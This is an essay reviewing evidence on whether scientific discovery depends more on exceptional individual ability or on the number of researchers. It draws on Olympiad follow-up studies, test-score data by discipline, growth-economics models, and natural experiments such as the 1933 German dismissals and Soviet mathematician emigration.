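Admission to graduate school distorts the comparison further. A department that weighs exam scores against references and research experience will admit someone with a mediocre score only if the rest of the application is strong. So admitted students with lower scores tend to be stronger in other ways, which hides some of the benefit of ability.

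The study shows that students' interests and working habits help to predict success even among those an elite department has already selected. The criteria for leadership probably exaggerate this, because they favor large numbers of papers and large grants, and working long hours helps more with these than with producing a single deep result.

### Inventors in Finland and high earners in Sweden

Finland and Sweden have tested nearly every young man called up for military service, so their records aren't limited to a selected group. In 2017 the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues linked the Finnish scores to patents and parents' incomes. Men with higher IQs were more likely to become inventors, and IQ was more strongly related to becoming an inventor than to becoming a doctor or a lawyer. Among brothers close in age, who share most of their family background, the one with the higher IQ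 was also more likely to invent. Men with richer parents were more likely to invent, but their parents' education and their own IQ accounted for much of this difference. High ability raised the chance of inventing more for men whose fathers had high incomes, which suggests that some able men from poorer families never got to use their ability.

The Swedish records at first seem to support a threshold. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg et al., 2023) compared men's wages with their cognitive test scores at 18 or 19. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

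But this study measures how able high earners are, whereas the threshold hypothesis concerns how much able people achieve. If able people were three times as likely as others to earn €60,000, and also three times as likely to earn €1 million, both incomes would have the same mix of people and so the same average ability, even though ability tripled a person's chance of reaching either. The plateau does imply that ability helps no more with reaching the very highest wages than with reaching high ones. Something else, such as luck, ambition or the choice of industry, must determine which high earners reach the very highest wages.

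Wages are also a poor measure of research achievement. A university may pay a brilliant mathematician and a mediocre one nearly the same, and a bank may pay either of them several times as much.

### Did the best adults stand out early?

A review in the journal *Science* seems to be evidence against choosing people for early promise at all. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, drew on 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers in science, music, sport, chess and other professions. They report that early and adult top performers are about 90% different people, and that among the best adults, those who reached the very top had performed worse in their early years than those just below them.

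Most of these comparisons concern early performance in a discipline, such as a chess rating at 14, which reflects training as well as ability. The finding is still relevant to how a field should recruit, because doctoral programmes and employers also judge people by early results.

The evidence for the negative relationship varies in quality. In chess, players who ranked in the world's top three between 2015 and 2024 peaked 48 rating points higher on average than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points lower at age 14. These groups had only 15 and nine players. In science, Güllich and colleagues compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, and found that the laureates' papers had ranked lower in citations early on. A smaller comparison of 45 German laureates with 307 winners of the top German science award found that the laureates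 had been less likely to get a scholarship as students and had taken longer to become full professors. They had also studied or worked in more fields, which may have helped them find one that suited them.

Several critics replied that selection could produce this pattern by itself. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) points out that short players do well in the NBA. This doesn't mean height is a handicap in basketball, because short players get into the league only if they are exceptionally good at everything else. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's argument that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, but that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship.

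As a small example of when this happens, suppose twenty researchers each get a score from 1 to 3 for their early work and another for their later work.

| Number of researchers | Later score 1 | Later score 2 | Later score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early score 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Early score 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Early score 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.59 among all twenty. Suppose an academy elects everyone whose scores add up to at least 5. Five people get in: two with scores of 2 and 3, two with 3 and 2, and one with 3 and 3. The correlation among these five is −0.67. Someone who studied only the academy's members would conclude that early success is a bad sign for a scientist, when it is actually a good one.

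If the academy instead looks only at later work and elects everyone with a later score of 2 or 3, the relationship between early and later scores stays positive. Members with a later score of 3 have an average early score of 2.33, and those with a later score of 2 have an average of 2.00. The relationship stays positive because choosing people by their later score doesn't change the average early score among people with the same later score.

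So the criticism holds only if early performance helped people get into the samples. That seems plausible for the Nobel comparison, since scientists are nominated for a body of work that may include their early papers. It could also be true of the athletes, if researchers found them through squads that early success had helped them join. The criticism is weaker for the chess players, whom Güllich and colleagues chose by adult ranking alone. The small sample is a bigger problem for that group, and players from different generations may have had different opportunities to raise their ratings by age 14.

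Güllich and colleagues consider whether their results could be a statistical artefact of range restriction or regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again), and argue that neither fits a negative relationship. They are right, since range restriction on its own weakens a correlation without reversing it. But this doesn't answer the objection about selecting people on a combination of early and later success.

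A later preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, examines that objection with simulations and with data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of things that help people early on, and that the size of the distortion depends on who remains in the sample and how narrowly one defines the elite. The negative relationship may still be real. Laureates may have started more slowly, for instance because unconventional work takes longer to win recognition, but the review's evidence can't distinguish this explanation from selection.

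### How different is 90% different?

The other headline figure depends on an unusual measure of overlap. Güllich and colleagues calculate the percentage of "identical" people as

P / (1 + P × (1 − R)/R),

where P is the share of early stars who became adult stars, and R is the share of adult stars who had been early stars. If there are E early stars and L adult stars, and s people are both, then P = s/E and R = s/L. The formula simplifies to

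s / (E + L − s),

which is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. Among international athletes, P is 18% and R is 28%, so the two groups are 12% the same people and 88% different.

This measure makes groups of unequal size look different regardless of how much they overlap. Güllich and colleagues compare children in the top 1% of cognitive ability, using 2,329 SMPY participants, with adults in the top 5% of earners, and report that the two groups are 99% different people. If every one of those children had grown up to be a top earner, the formula would still have given 80%. If ability and income were unrelated, 5% of the children would have become top earners, and the formula would have given 99.2%. If ability had doubled their chances, it would have given 98.3%. A figure of 99% is therefore almost no evidence about whether ability matters.

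The same problem occurs in a milder form when the groups are equal in size. If early and adult performance correlated at 0.7, which is very high for measurements taken years apart, about 26% of the early top 1% would be in the adult top 1%. By the formula, the two groups would be about 85% different.

Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that early stars have much better prospects than other people. Athletes who reach international junior championships have about 49 times the odds of reaching the senior ones. This is consistent with the 88% figure because far more people were never junior stars. In a country with 100,000 young athletes, suppose 1,000 compete internationally as juniors. If 18% of them compete internationally as adults, and these 180 people are 28% of all the adult internationals, another 463 come from the remaining 99,000 athletes. The odds ratio in this example is about 47,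 close to the real one.

A coach with only a few places should therefore give them to junior internationals, since 18% of them will succeed, compared with fewer than 0.5% of the others. But a country that trained only junior internationals would lose 72% of its future internationals. A scientific field faces a similar choice when it recruits people by their early results. How much it loses by being selective depends on whether the people it rejects can still enter later.

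## Do mathematics and theoretical physics depend more on exceptional ability than other fields?

Many scientists think that mathematics and theoretical physics depend on exceptional people more than other sciences do. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked theorists on a logarithmic scale, on which each class had contributed ten times as much as the next. He put Newton in class 0, Einstein in 0.5, and Bohr, Heisenberg and Dirac in class 1. He gave himself 2.5, and later promoted himself to 2. But Landau measured nothing, and he was ranking achievements, which also depend on luck and on being born in time for quantum mechanics. Another theorist guessed that only one person in 100,000 could do high-level theoretical physics, which would put the threshold at about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

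One reason people give is that a proof or calculation can be a long chain of steps, all of which must be right. Someone who gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes a ten-step argument without error 90% of the time, and someone at 0.98 does so 82% of the time. Over 100 steps, the figures are 37% and 13%. This argument applies Kremer's O-ring model to one person's reasoning. The real effect is presumably weaker, because mathematicians check their work and divide long proofs into smaller results that they prove separately.

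Theorists also need little equipment. In experimental biology, money, instruments and staff account for much of the difference in output between laboratories. Where these matter less, ability accounts for a larger share of the differences in output, so the two are more strongly correlated. This doesn't mean that ability has a larger effect, because one more standard deviation of ability could multiply output by the same factor in theory and in experimental biology.

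Mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, so only one person needs to solve each problem, and the most able people are the most likely to do so. But checking also makes it safer to let more people try, since a correct proof counts just as much if it comes from an unknown amateur or an AI system.

### A higher bar or a steeper slope

A field can depend more on exceptional ability because people need more ability to do usable work in it at all, which limits how many can usefully join. Contributions can also rise more steeply with ability above that minimum, so that newcomers near the minimum contribute much less than the people at the top.

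When the eminent people in one field score higher than those in another, the cause could be either a higher bar for entry or a steeper slope, meaning that output rises faster with ability. Suppose that output doubles with each SD of ability in two fields, and that the bar is at +2 SD in one and +3 SD in the other. If we average the ability of each field's researchers, weighted by output, the exponential model gives +2.47 SD in the first field and +3.34 SD in the second. The difference is about 13 IQ points, although the slopes are identical. If output in the first field instead rose tenfold with each SD, its average would be +2.92 SD with the bar still at +2 SD.

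Comparing eminent people with ordinary members of their own field is more informative. People above +2 SD in ability average +2.37 SD. Weighting by output raises that average by only 0.10 SD if output doubles with each SD of ability, and by 0.55 SD if output increases tenfold.

### Test scores by discipline

Entrance exams are the simplest evidence of how much ability each field requires. In the early 2000s, people who took the GRE and intended to study physics averaged about 740 out of 800 on the quantitative part, compared with about 730 for mathematics, 680 for chemistry and 630 for biology. The gap between physics and biology was about 0.7 standard deviations of all test-takers' scores. The order was different on the verbal part, where philosophy applicants averaged about 590, physics applicants 530 and mathematics applicants 500, although many of the physics and mathematics applicants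 were not native English speakers.

These averages understate the differences between the most selective departments, because the quantitative part of the exam is too easy for their students. Around 2008, physics students entering Caltech averaged 780 out of 800, and students accepted by the University of Chicago's philosophy department had a median of 740. The two groups' scores could differ only slightly, even if their mathematical abilities were far apart.

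*Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018) gives an average IQ of nearly 140 for people with physics doctorates, citing a 1961 study by Harmon. This figure may be too high, because American researchers of the period often used the army's test scale, which has a standard deviation of 20 points. A score of 140 on that scale is 130 on the usual one.

Students in a field can be better at mathematics, on average, than the field requires. People who are good at mathematics may choose physics because they enjoy it, and people who intend to study physics have practised more mathematics. Still, physics students have to follow the mathematics to pass their courses, so much of the difference probably reflects what the work requires.

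### Anne Roe's eminent scientists

In the late 1940s and early 1950s the psychologist Anne Roe tested eminent scientists. Her subjects were 64 men in the physical, biological and social sciences, according to Feminist Voices' short biography *Anne Roe*. She gave them verbal, spatial and mathematical problems from the company behind the SAT. The median number of correct answers in each group was as follows:

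| Group | Verbal | Spatial | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physicists | 64.2 | 13.8 | test too easy |
| Experimental physicists | 46.6 | 11.7 | test too easy |
| Psychologists | 57.7 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| Anthropologists | 61.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| Biologists | 56.6 | 9.4 | 16.8 |

The theoretical physicists did best on the verbal and spatial tests, the two that everyone took, though there were only 12 of them. Roe gave the mathematical test only to the other scientists, because the few physicists who tried it solved nearly every problem. The physicists were somewhat younger than the rest, and spatial scores fell with age, so age explains some of their lead on the spatial test. It can't explain why the theorists did so much better on the verbal test than the experimenters, who came last. This suggests that the demands of theoretical physics differ from those of physics in general.

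People often quote Roe's results as IQs, with medians of 166 for verbal, 137 for spatial and 154 for mathematical ability. The essay *Your IQ isn't 160. No one's is* objects that she started out with "no norms for this test". She converted the scores using a group of doctoral students who had taken both her test and a standard IQ test. The top mathematical score, which two geneticists and a psychologist reached, became an IQ of 194. On a normal curve, about one person in five billion scores that high, yet Roe would have found three among fewer than 64 people. The conversion must therefore be badly wrong at the top. This error doesn't affect the comparison between groups, which uses only the raw scores.

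Roe didn't give the same tests to ordinary physicists and biologists, so we can't tell from her data how much extra ability helps within a field. Her results could mean that theoretical physics requires a higher minimum level of ability than other fields, that extra ability helps more there, or both.

Such tests may also favour mathematical fields. Scientific American's *Are assessments of scientific intelligence biased toward mathematically oriented fields?* notes that laypeople asked to name the most brilliant scientists will mention Einstein, Feynman and Hawking before Darwin, Crick and Pauling, and calls this view of intelligence a little biased. Perhaps a great naturalist's ability to notice things is equally rare, but no exam measures it. Exams can show that mathematics demands more of the reasoning they test, but not that it demands more talent of every kind.

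### Expectations of brilliance

In 2015 the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues asked about 1,800 American academics in 30 disciplines whether success in their discipline requires a special talent that nobody can teach. Philosophers and mathematicians were among those who agreed most strongly. Disciplines that put more weight on such talent awarded a smaller share of their doctorates to women. Leslie and colleagues suggested that stereotypes were responsible, since people less often think of women as brilliant.

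They also considered whether these disciplines were more selective, but found that departments' admission rates did not explain the pattern. Admission rates are a weak test of how much ability a field requires, because people who find the mathematics too hard don't usually apply.

The economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn replied in the same year that beliefs about brilliance no longer predicted the share of women once they controlled for GRE scores. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that academics' perceptions of the ability a field requires are a proxy for the ability it actually requires. Cimpian and Leslie answered that Ginther and Kahn's explanatory variables were too closely correlated for a regression to separate their effects, and that beliefs about brilliance still predicted the share of women in analyses that avoided this problem. The dispute probably can't be settled decisively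 with only 30 disciplines to compare.

The dispute is mainly about why some fields have few women, and neither side measured how output rises with ability. If beliefs about the need for brilliance follow test scores, they are a second, less direct measure of the ability a field requires. Otherwise, they may only reflect the field's traditions about itself. That possibility is hard to dismiss, because philosophers believe their field requires brilliance about as firmly as mathematicians do, even though philosophy has few problems whose solutions everyone can check.

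### Olympiad contestants twenty years later

The best evidence about the slope comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest to which each country sends up to six secondary-school students. Contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) used databases of mathematics doctorates and publications to follow all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. It compared contestants from the same country and the same year's contest.

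Contestants averaged 16 points, with an SD of about 11. Each extra point went with 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.3% more citations. Higher scorers were also more likely to achieve every other success that Agarwal and Gaule measured. If the chance of a success rises exponentially with the score, and scores are roughly normal, we can estimate its growth rate per SD, k, by dividing the gain per point by the average chance and multiplying by the SD. For speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour for leading researchers, k is about (0.12/0.9) × 11.3, or 1.5, so each extra SD of score multiplies the chance by about 4.5.

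| Outcome | Share of contestants | Gain per point (percentage points) | Estimated factor per SD of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 21.9% | 1.01 | 1.7 |
| Doctorate from a top-10 programme | 6.8% | 0.54 | 2.5 |
| Speaker at the International Congress | 0.9% | 0.12 | 4.5 |
| Fields Medal | about 0.2% | 0.03 | 5 to 10 |

The slope is steeper for rarer achievements. The estimate for the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, is very rough because fewer than ten of the contestants won it. The estimate for speaking at the congress is more reliable because about 40 of them did so. Points on the two hardest problems predicted all these outcomes better than points on the other four, as one would expect if differences at the very top matter.

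The publication figure, 2.6%, is harder to interpret. Most contestants never became mathematicians and published nothing, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to each person's publication count before taking logarithms. Going from no papers to one then counts as much as going from nine to 19. High scorers are more likely to enter mathematics, and those who enter may also publish more, so the figure combines both effects.

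Comparing only people with doctorates in mathematics partly avoids this problem. The 145 gold medallists in this group were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading programmes. They also had more publications and citations, but by a much smaller margin. The factor of 50 depends on a handful of people, and the Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians under about 40, which favours those who start early. Even so, ability at 18 seems to matter more for changing the direction of mathematics than for producing ordinary papers.

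These slopes can't be compared directly with the factor of about 2.2 for patents among mathematically precocious children, because one SD of score among Olympiad contestants is a much smaller difference in ability than one SD in the whole population. If the contestants were everyone above +4 SD, the spread of ability among them would be only 0.22 SD, and a factor of 4.5 per SD of score would become roughly a thousandfold per population SD. That is too large to be credible, so the score must also reflect things such as training and a liking for mathematics.

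Training matters. A randomised trial that Gaule and coauthors reported in 2026 gave some pupils access to an advanced mathematics course. Among participants who later reached the International Mathematical Olympiad, those with access did better on problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Agarwal and Gaule allow for this by defining talent as problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whether it comes from innate ability or practice.

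### Do the medals themselves help?

A medal might cause later success by impressing universities or giving a student confidence. Agarwal and Gaule test this in their appendix. Medals depend only on points, and contestants don't know the thresholds in advance. In 2000, a gold medal took 30 points, a silver 21 and a bronze 11. Someone with 29 points is almost as good as someone with 30, so if medals themselves help, contestants just above a threshold should have clearly better careers than those just below it.

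They found no detectable jump at the medal thresholds. Narrowly crossing one raised the estimated chance of a doctorate by 1.4 percentage points (standard error 2.5) and publications by about 1% (standard error 7%). The test can't rule out a modest benefit. But the upper end of the 95% interval for doctorates is about 6 percentage points, while scoring ten more points, roughly the distance between one medal and the next, is associated with a gain of ten percentage points. Medals therefore probably don't explain the whole relationship.

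The estimates for gold medals alone are too imprecise to be useful. Winning a bronze medal appeared to lower the chance of a doctorate by 11 percentage points, but this may well be a fluke among so many comparisons. The test also doesn't measure any benefit of reaching the IMO or preparing for it, because people on both sides of a medal threshold had done both.

### Equal scores from poorer countries

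High ability was not enough to make someone a productive mathematician. Contestants from low-income countries published about 29% less and received about 43% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score (log differences of 0.34 and 0.56). They were also about half as likely to get a doctorate from a top-10 programme.

Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly what causes the gap. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and their contestants may need to choose careers that pay sooner. Some may have entered the contest mainly to get into a good university, or trained harder for it, in which case an equal score would overstate their research ability. Even so, access to good teachers and colleagues probably matters in mathematics too, because the gap is large for a subject that supposedly needs only pen and paper.

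If contestants from low- and middle-income countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, all the contestants together would have published about 10% more and received 17% more citations. Mathematics as a whole could gain less than this if the contestants from poorer countries took jobs from other people, as Soviet mathematicians did when they moved to America.

More talented people may be lost before the contest than after it. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. About 90% of contestants are male. Even a field that requires exceptional ability could therefore find many more people who have it.

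### How a strong signal can miss most winners

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) extended this work to the Olympiads in physics, chemistry, biology and informatics. It reports that Olympiad medallists win about a tenth of the top science prizes, and that a medallist is 20 times as likely to win one as a graduate of a top university. Three in 100 IMO gold medallists win a major prize. In a 2024 draft that used a list of 126 awards, medallists had won 5% of the prizes (107 of 2,124), and one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won one.

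Olympiad medallists are far more likely than other people to win a prize, but they make up a small minority of prize winners because there are so few of them. About 1,000 people win Olympiad medals each year, out of roughly 130 million born in a typical year. If these 1,000 get 10% of the prizes, each of them is about 14,000 times as likely to win one as a person without a medal. Medallists' share is also small because many of today's prize winners were teenagers before the Olympiads were widespread.

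This is consistent with Güllich and colleagues' finding that early and adult stars are mostly different people. The two groups are more than 99% different when their measure is applied to the 2024 draft's roughly 21,000 medallists and 2,124 prizes, but the measure exaggerates the difference between groups of such unequal size.

A mathematics department that admitted only medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would exclude most of the people who go on to win major prizes. Agarwal and Gaule similarly say that people can succeed in mathematics without having done well at the IMO.

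### Do other fields have a flatter slope?

The 2024 draft allows a rough comparison between fields. IMO contestants won 12.6% of the prizes in mathematics. The draft's figures imply that Olympiad contestants of any kind won at most about 2% of the prizes in all other subjects. Chemistry Olympiad contestants won one prize, and biology Olympiad contestants won none.

Agarwal and colleagues looked up the 100 best performers in each Olympiad of 2000 and found that 66% of the chemists had earned doctorates, compared with 65% of the mathematicians and 48% of the biologists. The young chemists went into research just as often as the mathematicians, so leaving science doesn't explain why their early success was a much weaker predictor of who would become outstanding.

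We would expect this if mathematics had a steeper slope, but age could explain some of the difference. The biology Olympiad began only in 1990, and scientists often wait decades for a major prize in biology or chemistry, while the Fields Medal goes to young mathematicians.

The exams also differ. The biology Olympiad has about 100 theoretical questions on a broad syllabus, as well as laboratory work, so it probably rewards knowledge more than the IMO does. Agarwal and colleagues add that mathematics competitions reach more pupils, which would make the winners a more select group. They doubt that the need for resources or luck in other sciences fully explains the difference, because IMO contestants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than contestants from either the physics or the informatics Olympiad won in all subjects. The IMO may be the best of these tests at finding research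 ability, in which case its contestants' success is weaker evidence about mathematics than it first appears.

The data show that mathematics and physics have a higher bar for entry than other fields, at least in the kind of reasoning that exams measure, and that within mathematics the chance of the rarest achievements rises steeply with ability. It is much less certain whether that chance rises more steeply than in other sciences, because nobody has followed equally able young people into several fields and measured their output in the same way.

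The case for a steep slope is weaker still in theoretical physics. Physics Olympiad medallists were only about three times as likely to win a major prize as graduates of top universities, compared with about 30 times for IMO medallists. The contest's age is a poor explanation for the lower figure, since the physics Olympiad began in 1967 and informatics medallists did better even though their contest started 22 years later. However, the physics contest includes an experimental exam, and the prize figures combine theorists with experimenters, so they could hide a steep slope among theorists alone.

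## What happens to discovery when a field gains or loses people?

The Olympiad studies follow individuals, so they show who is likely to make discoveries. They don't show how much a whole field gains when more people join, because researchers also teach one another, duplicate one another's work and compete for the same jobs. Economists who study long-run growth have the most developed theory of these field-wide effects, and it mostly supports the view that progress depends more on the number of researchers than on exceptional ability.

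### The idea production function

Their usual starting point is a formula called the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas add to it, and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the general productivity of research. The exponent λ determines how strongly this rate depends on the number of researchers, and φ determines how strongly it depends on the existing stock of knowledge.

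In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) explains that past discoveries make today's researchers more productive if φ is positive. If φ is negative, people make the easy discoveries first, and research becomes like fishing in a pond where each fish is harder to catch than the last.

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. If λ is 0.75, the flow rises by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68, and if λ is 0.5, by a factor of 1.41. One more researcher adds λ times the average researcher's output, so if λ is 0.5, a newcomer as able as everyone else adds only half the average.

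The time a field of constant size takes to reach a given level of knowledge is proportional to 1/L^λ, whatever φ is. So a field with twice as many people gets there in 60% of the time if λ is 0.75, and in 71% of the time if λ is 0.5, whether its problems are getting easier or harder.

### A million years of population growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, makes the boldest argument for numbers, applying it to the whole human population. He assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. He also assumes, following Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer people. Under these assumptions, a larger population makes technology grow faster, which in turn makes the population grow faster, so the growth rate of population should rise in proportion to its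 size.

Until recently, the world's population grew faster as it got larger. Kremer estimates that it grew 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and about 2% a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods going back a million years, each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more growth per year (standard error 0.03). Population size explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave long periods more weight.

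The end of the last ice age provides a second test. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is also their order by land area, and so probably by initial population. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. The Tasmanians had even lost the ability to make bone tools, so a very small population may struggle to keep the knowledge it already has. But larger regions also have more plants and animals to domesticate, and the comparison covers only four regions.

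When Kremer combines the historical pattern with modern growth rates, he gets a λ of about 1.2, which would mean that doubling the number of people multiplies the flow of ideas by 2.3. This estimate is plausible for whole societies, because larger ones have cities, bigger markets and more specialised occupations, but it is weak evidence about the effect of doubling a modern research field's staff.

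Kremer's data are also no evidence against the importance of exceptional people, since the data could look the same if a handful of geniuses had invented everything. Doubling a whole population doubles the number of geniuses along with everyone else. Jones traces the argument for large populations to the economist William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that one ingenious person is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400.

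### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

Modern data show that research needs more and more people to keep up its pace. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled roughly every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper found falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms it examined. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep growth constant. The paper calculates an effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, rather than using a simple headcount.

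Chips must have become harder to improve, because crowding alone can't explain the result. If λ were 0.5, 18 times as many researchers should have made 4.2 times as much progress, and if it were 0.75, 8.7 times as much. Recruiting less able people can't explain the result either, as long as each of them added something.

Chips have become harder to improve in percentage terms. But each doubling adds as many transistors per chip as all the earlier doublings together, so progress per researcher has risen enormously if we count transistors instead of doublings. Percentages seem right for measuring economic growth. It is less clear that they are right for a science, since the tenth major theorem in a subject may count for as much as the first.

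According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up applied the same method outside the United States and also found declining productivity. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the explanation and suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. That could explain slow productivity growth across an economy, but it fits chips poorly, since manufacturers had no trouble selling denser ones.

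If ideas get harder to find, a field that stays the same size will slow down. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) argues that for more than 50 years the US economy has grown faster than it can in the long run, partly because a growing share of people worldwide went into research, and that share can't rise forever.

### Why twice the people may produce less than twice as much

In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) give research effort an exponent, λ, below 1 to represent what they call "stepping on toes". Two researchers may make the same discovery independently, or several firms may race for the same patent. (They measure effort by spending, but the exponent works the same way for the number of researchers.) Suppose a field has 100 promising approaches and each researcher picks one at random. Fifty researchers will try about 40 different approaches,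 and 100 researchers will try about 63. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the number of approaches tried by only about 1.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.68. Some of this duplication is useful, because a second attempt may catch a mistake in the first.

Newcomers may also be less able than the people already in the field. If a field that employs everyone above +3 SD in ability lowers its bar to +2 SD, it gets about 17 times as many people. In the exponential model, its output rises ninefold if the ability slope is 2, but only 2.5-fold if the slope is 10. An economist who saw only the growth in people and output would estimate λ at 0.78 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. So an estimate of λ from a field's history already includes some of the effect of ability, and the dispute over numbers is partly a dispute over the ability slope.

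A field can avoid this dilution by recruiting equally able people it used to miss. Jones calls this "finding new Einsteins" and points to talented people in China and India, and to women whom barriers kept from becoming inventors. The Olympiad contestants from poorer countries are another example.

Jobs and attention are limited too. If universities don't create more jobs, newcomers can enter only by replacing someone, and L doesn't rise. Even if there are enough jobs, researchers can't read ten times as many papers when their field publishes ten times as many.

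### Professors dismissed in 1933

The effect of a field's size on its rate of discovery is hard to measure, because people are drawn to fields that are already making discoveries. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which a field gained or lost people for reasons unrelated to its science.

In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government removed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, most of them because they were Jewish. The University of Göttingen, then perhaps the world's leading centre of mathematics, lost Emmy Noether, Richard Courant and Hermann Weyl, while some other departments lost nobody. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used these uneven losses to estimate how professors affect their doctoral students. Waldinger measured a department's quality by citations, using records from the 1920s and 1930s, as Clarivate describes.

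A fall of one standard deviation in the quality of the professors made a student 13 percentage points less likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal, 10 points less likely to become a full professor, and 16 points less likely ever to be cited. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) adds that the students of highly cited professors suffered most. This is evidence that quality matters, and it suggests that exceptional researchers contribute more than their own papers show. But the dismissals also disrupted students' lives in other ways, and losing a supervisor halfway through a doctorate is worse than having a mediocre one from the start.

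Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, asked whether the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed became less productive after losing good colleagues. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of a professor's local colleagues had no effect on productivity, but the quality of coauthors, wherever they worked, had a large effect. The output of established scientists in a department therefore seems to be roughly additive. Under the O-ring model, losing someone like Noether would have damaged everyone's work.

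In a 2016 study of whole departments, Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. Losing star scientists did particular damage. The dismissals left departments both smaller and worse, so the study mixes the effects of numbers and quality. The departments soon recovered from the bombing, but the effects of the dismissals lasted for decades. A department can usually fill empty posts within a few years, so those that lost eminent scientists evidently could not attract others as good.

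### Soviet mathematicians and German chemists

Two studies of scientists who moved to the United States reached opposite conclusions about whether newcomers enlarge a field. More than 1,000 mathematicians left the Soviet Union around the time of its collapse, and about 30% of them settled in America, according to a summary by the NBER, an American economics research organisation. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet specialities to those who worked on other topics, before and after 1992.

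The Americans whose research areas overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive. More of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing, and they wrote fewer exceptionally influential papers, known in the study as "home runs". The Soviet mathematicians' work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased total output.

This is mainly evidence about competition for a fixed number of posts, since American universities didn't create hundreds of new mathematics professorships because hundreds of good mathematicians had arrived. It also seems to count against the view that output rises steeply with ability, because many of the émigrés were renowned, and replacing average mathematicians with renowned ones should have increased total output even with the number of posts fixed. But journals print a limited number of pages and readers cite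 a limited number of papers, so publications and citations might have stayed about the same even if American mathematics had become much better.

In chemistry, by contrast, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the research fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany for the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, measured this rise by comparison with patents in the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again found a substantial increase.

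The inventors who already worked in these fields did not become more productive. The increase came from new people whom the émigrés attracted, so it depended on both the ability of a few chemists and the number of researchers who joined them. Some of the newcomers would probably have invented things in other fields, in which case 31% overstates the gain to American chemistry as a whole.

One explanation for the difference is that chemical firms could hire more inventors when there were profitable things to invent, while mathematicians depended on university posts. If so, the case for adding people to a field is stronger when its budget can grow too. Another explanation is that patents can increase more freely than articles in leading journals. Moser and colleagues explain in a summary for the Cato Institute that patents measure innovation well in chemistry but poorly in physics, where much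 of the émigrés' work was secret.

### When a star dies

Eminent scientists can also keep other people out of their field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares small areas of the life sciences whose leading figure died early with similar areas whose leading figure lived on. An earlier version of the study covers 452 such deaths.

Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published far fewer papers in the star's area, while papers by everyone else increased by 8.6% on average. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many came from scientists new to the area. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% after a star's death and did not recover.

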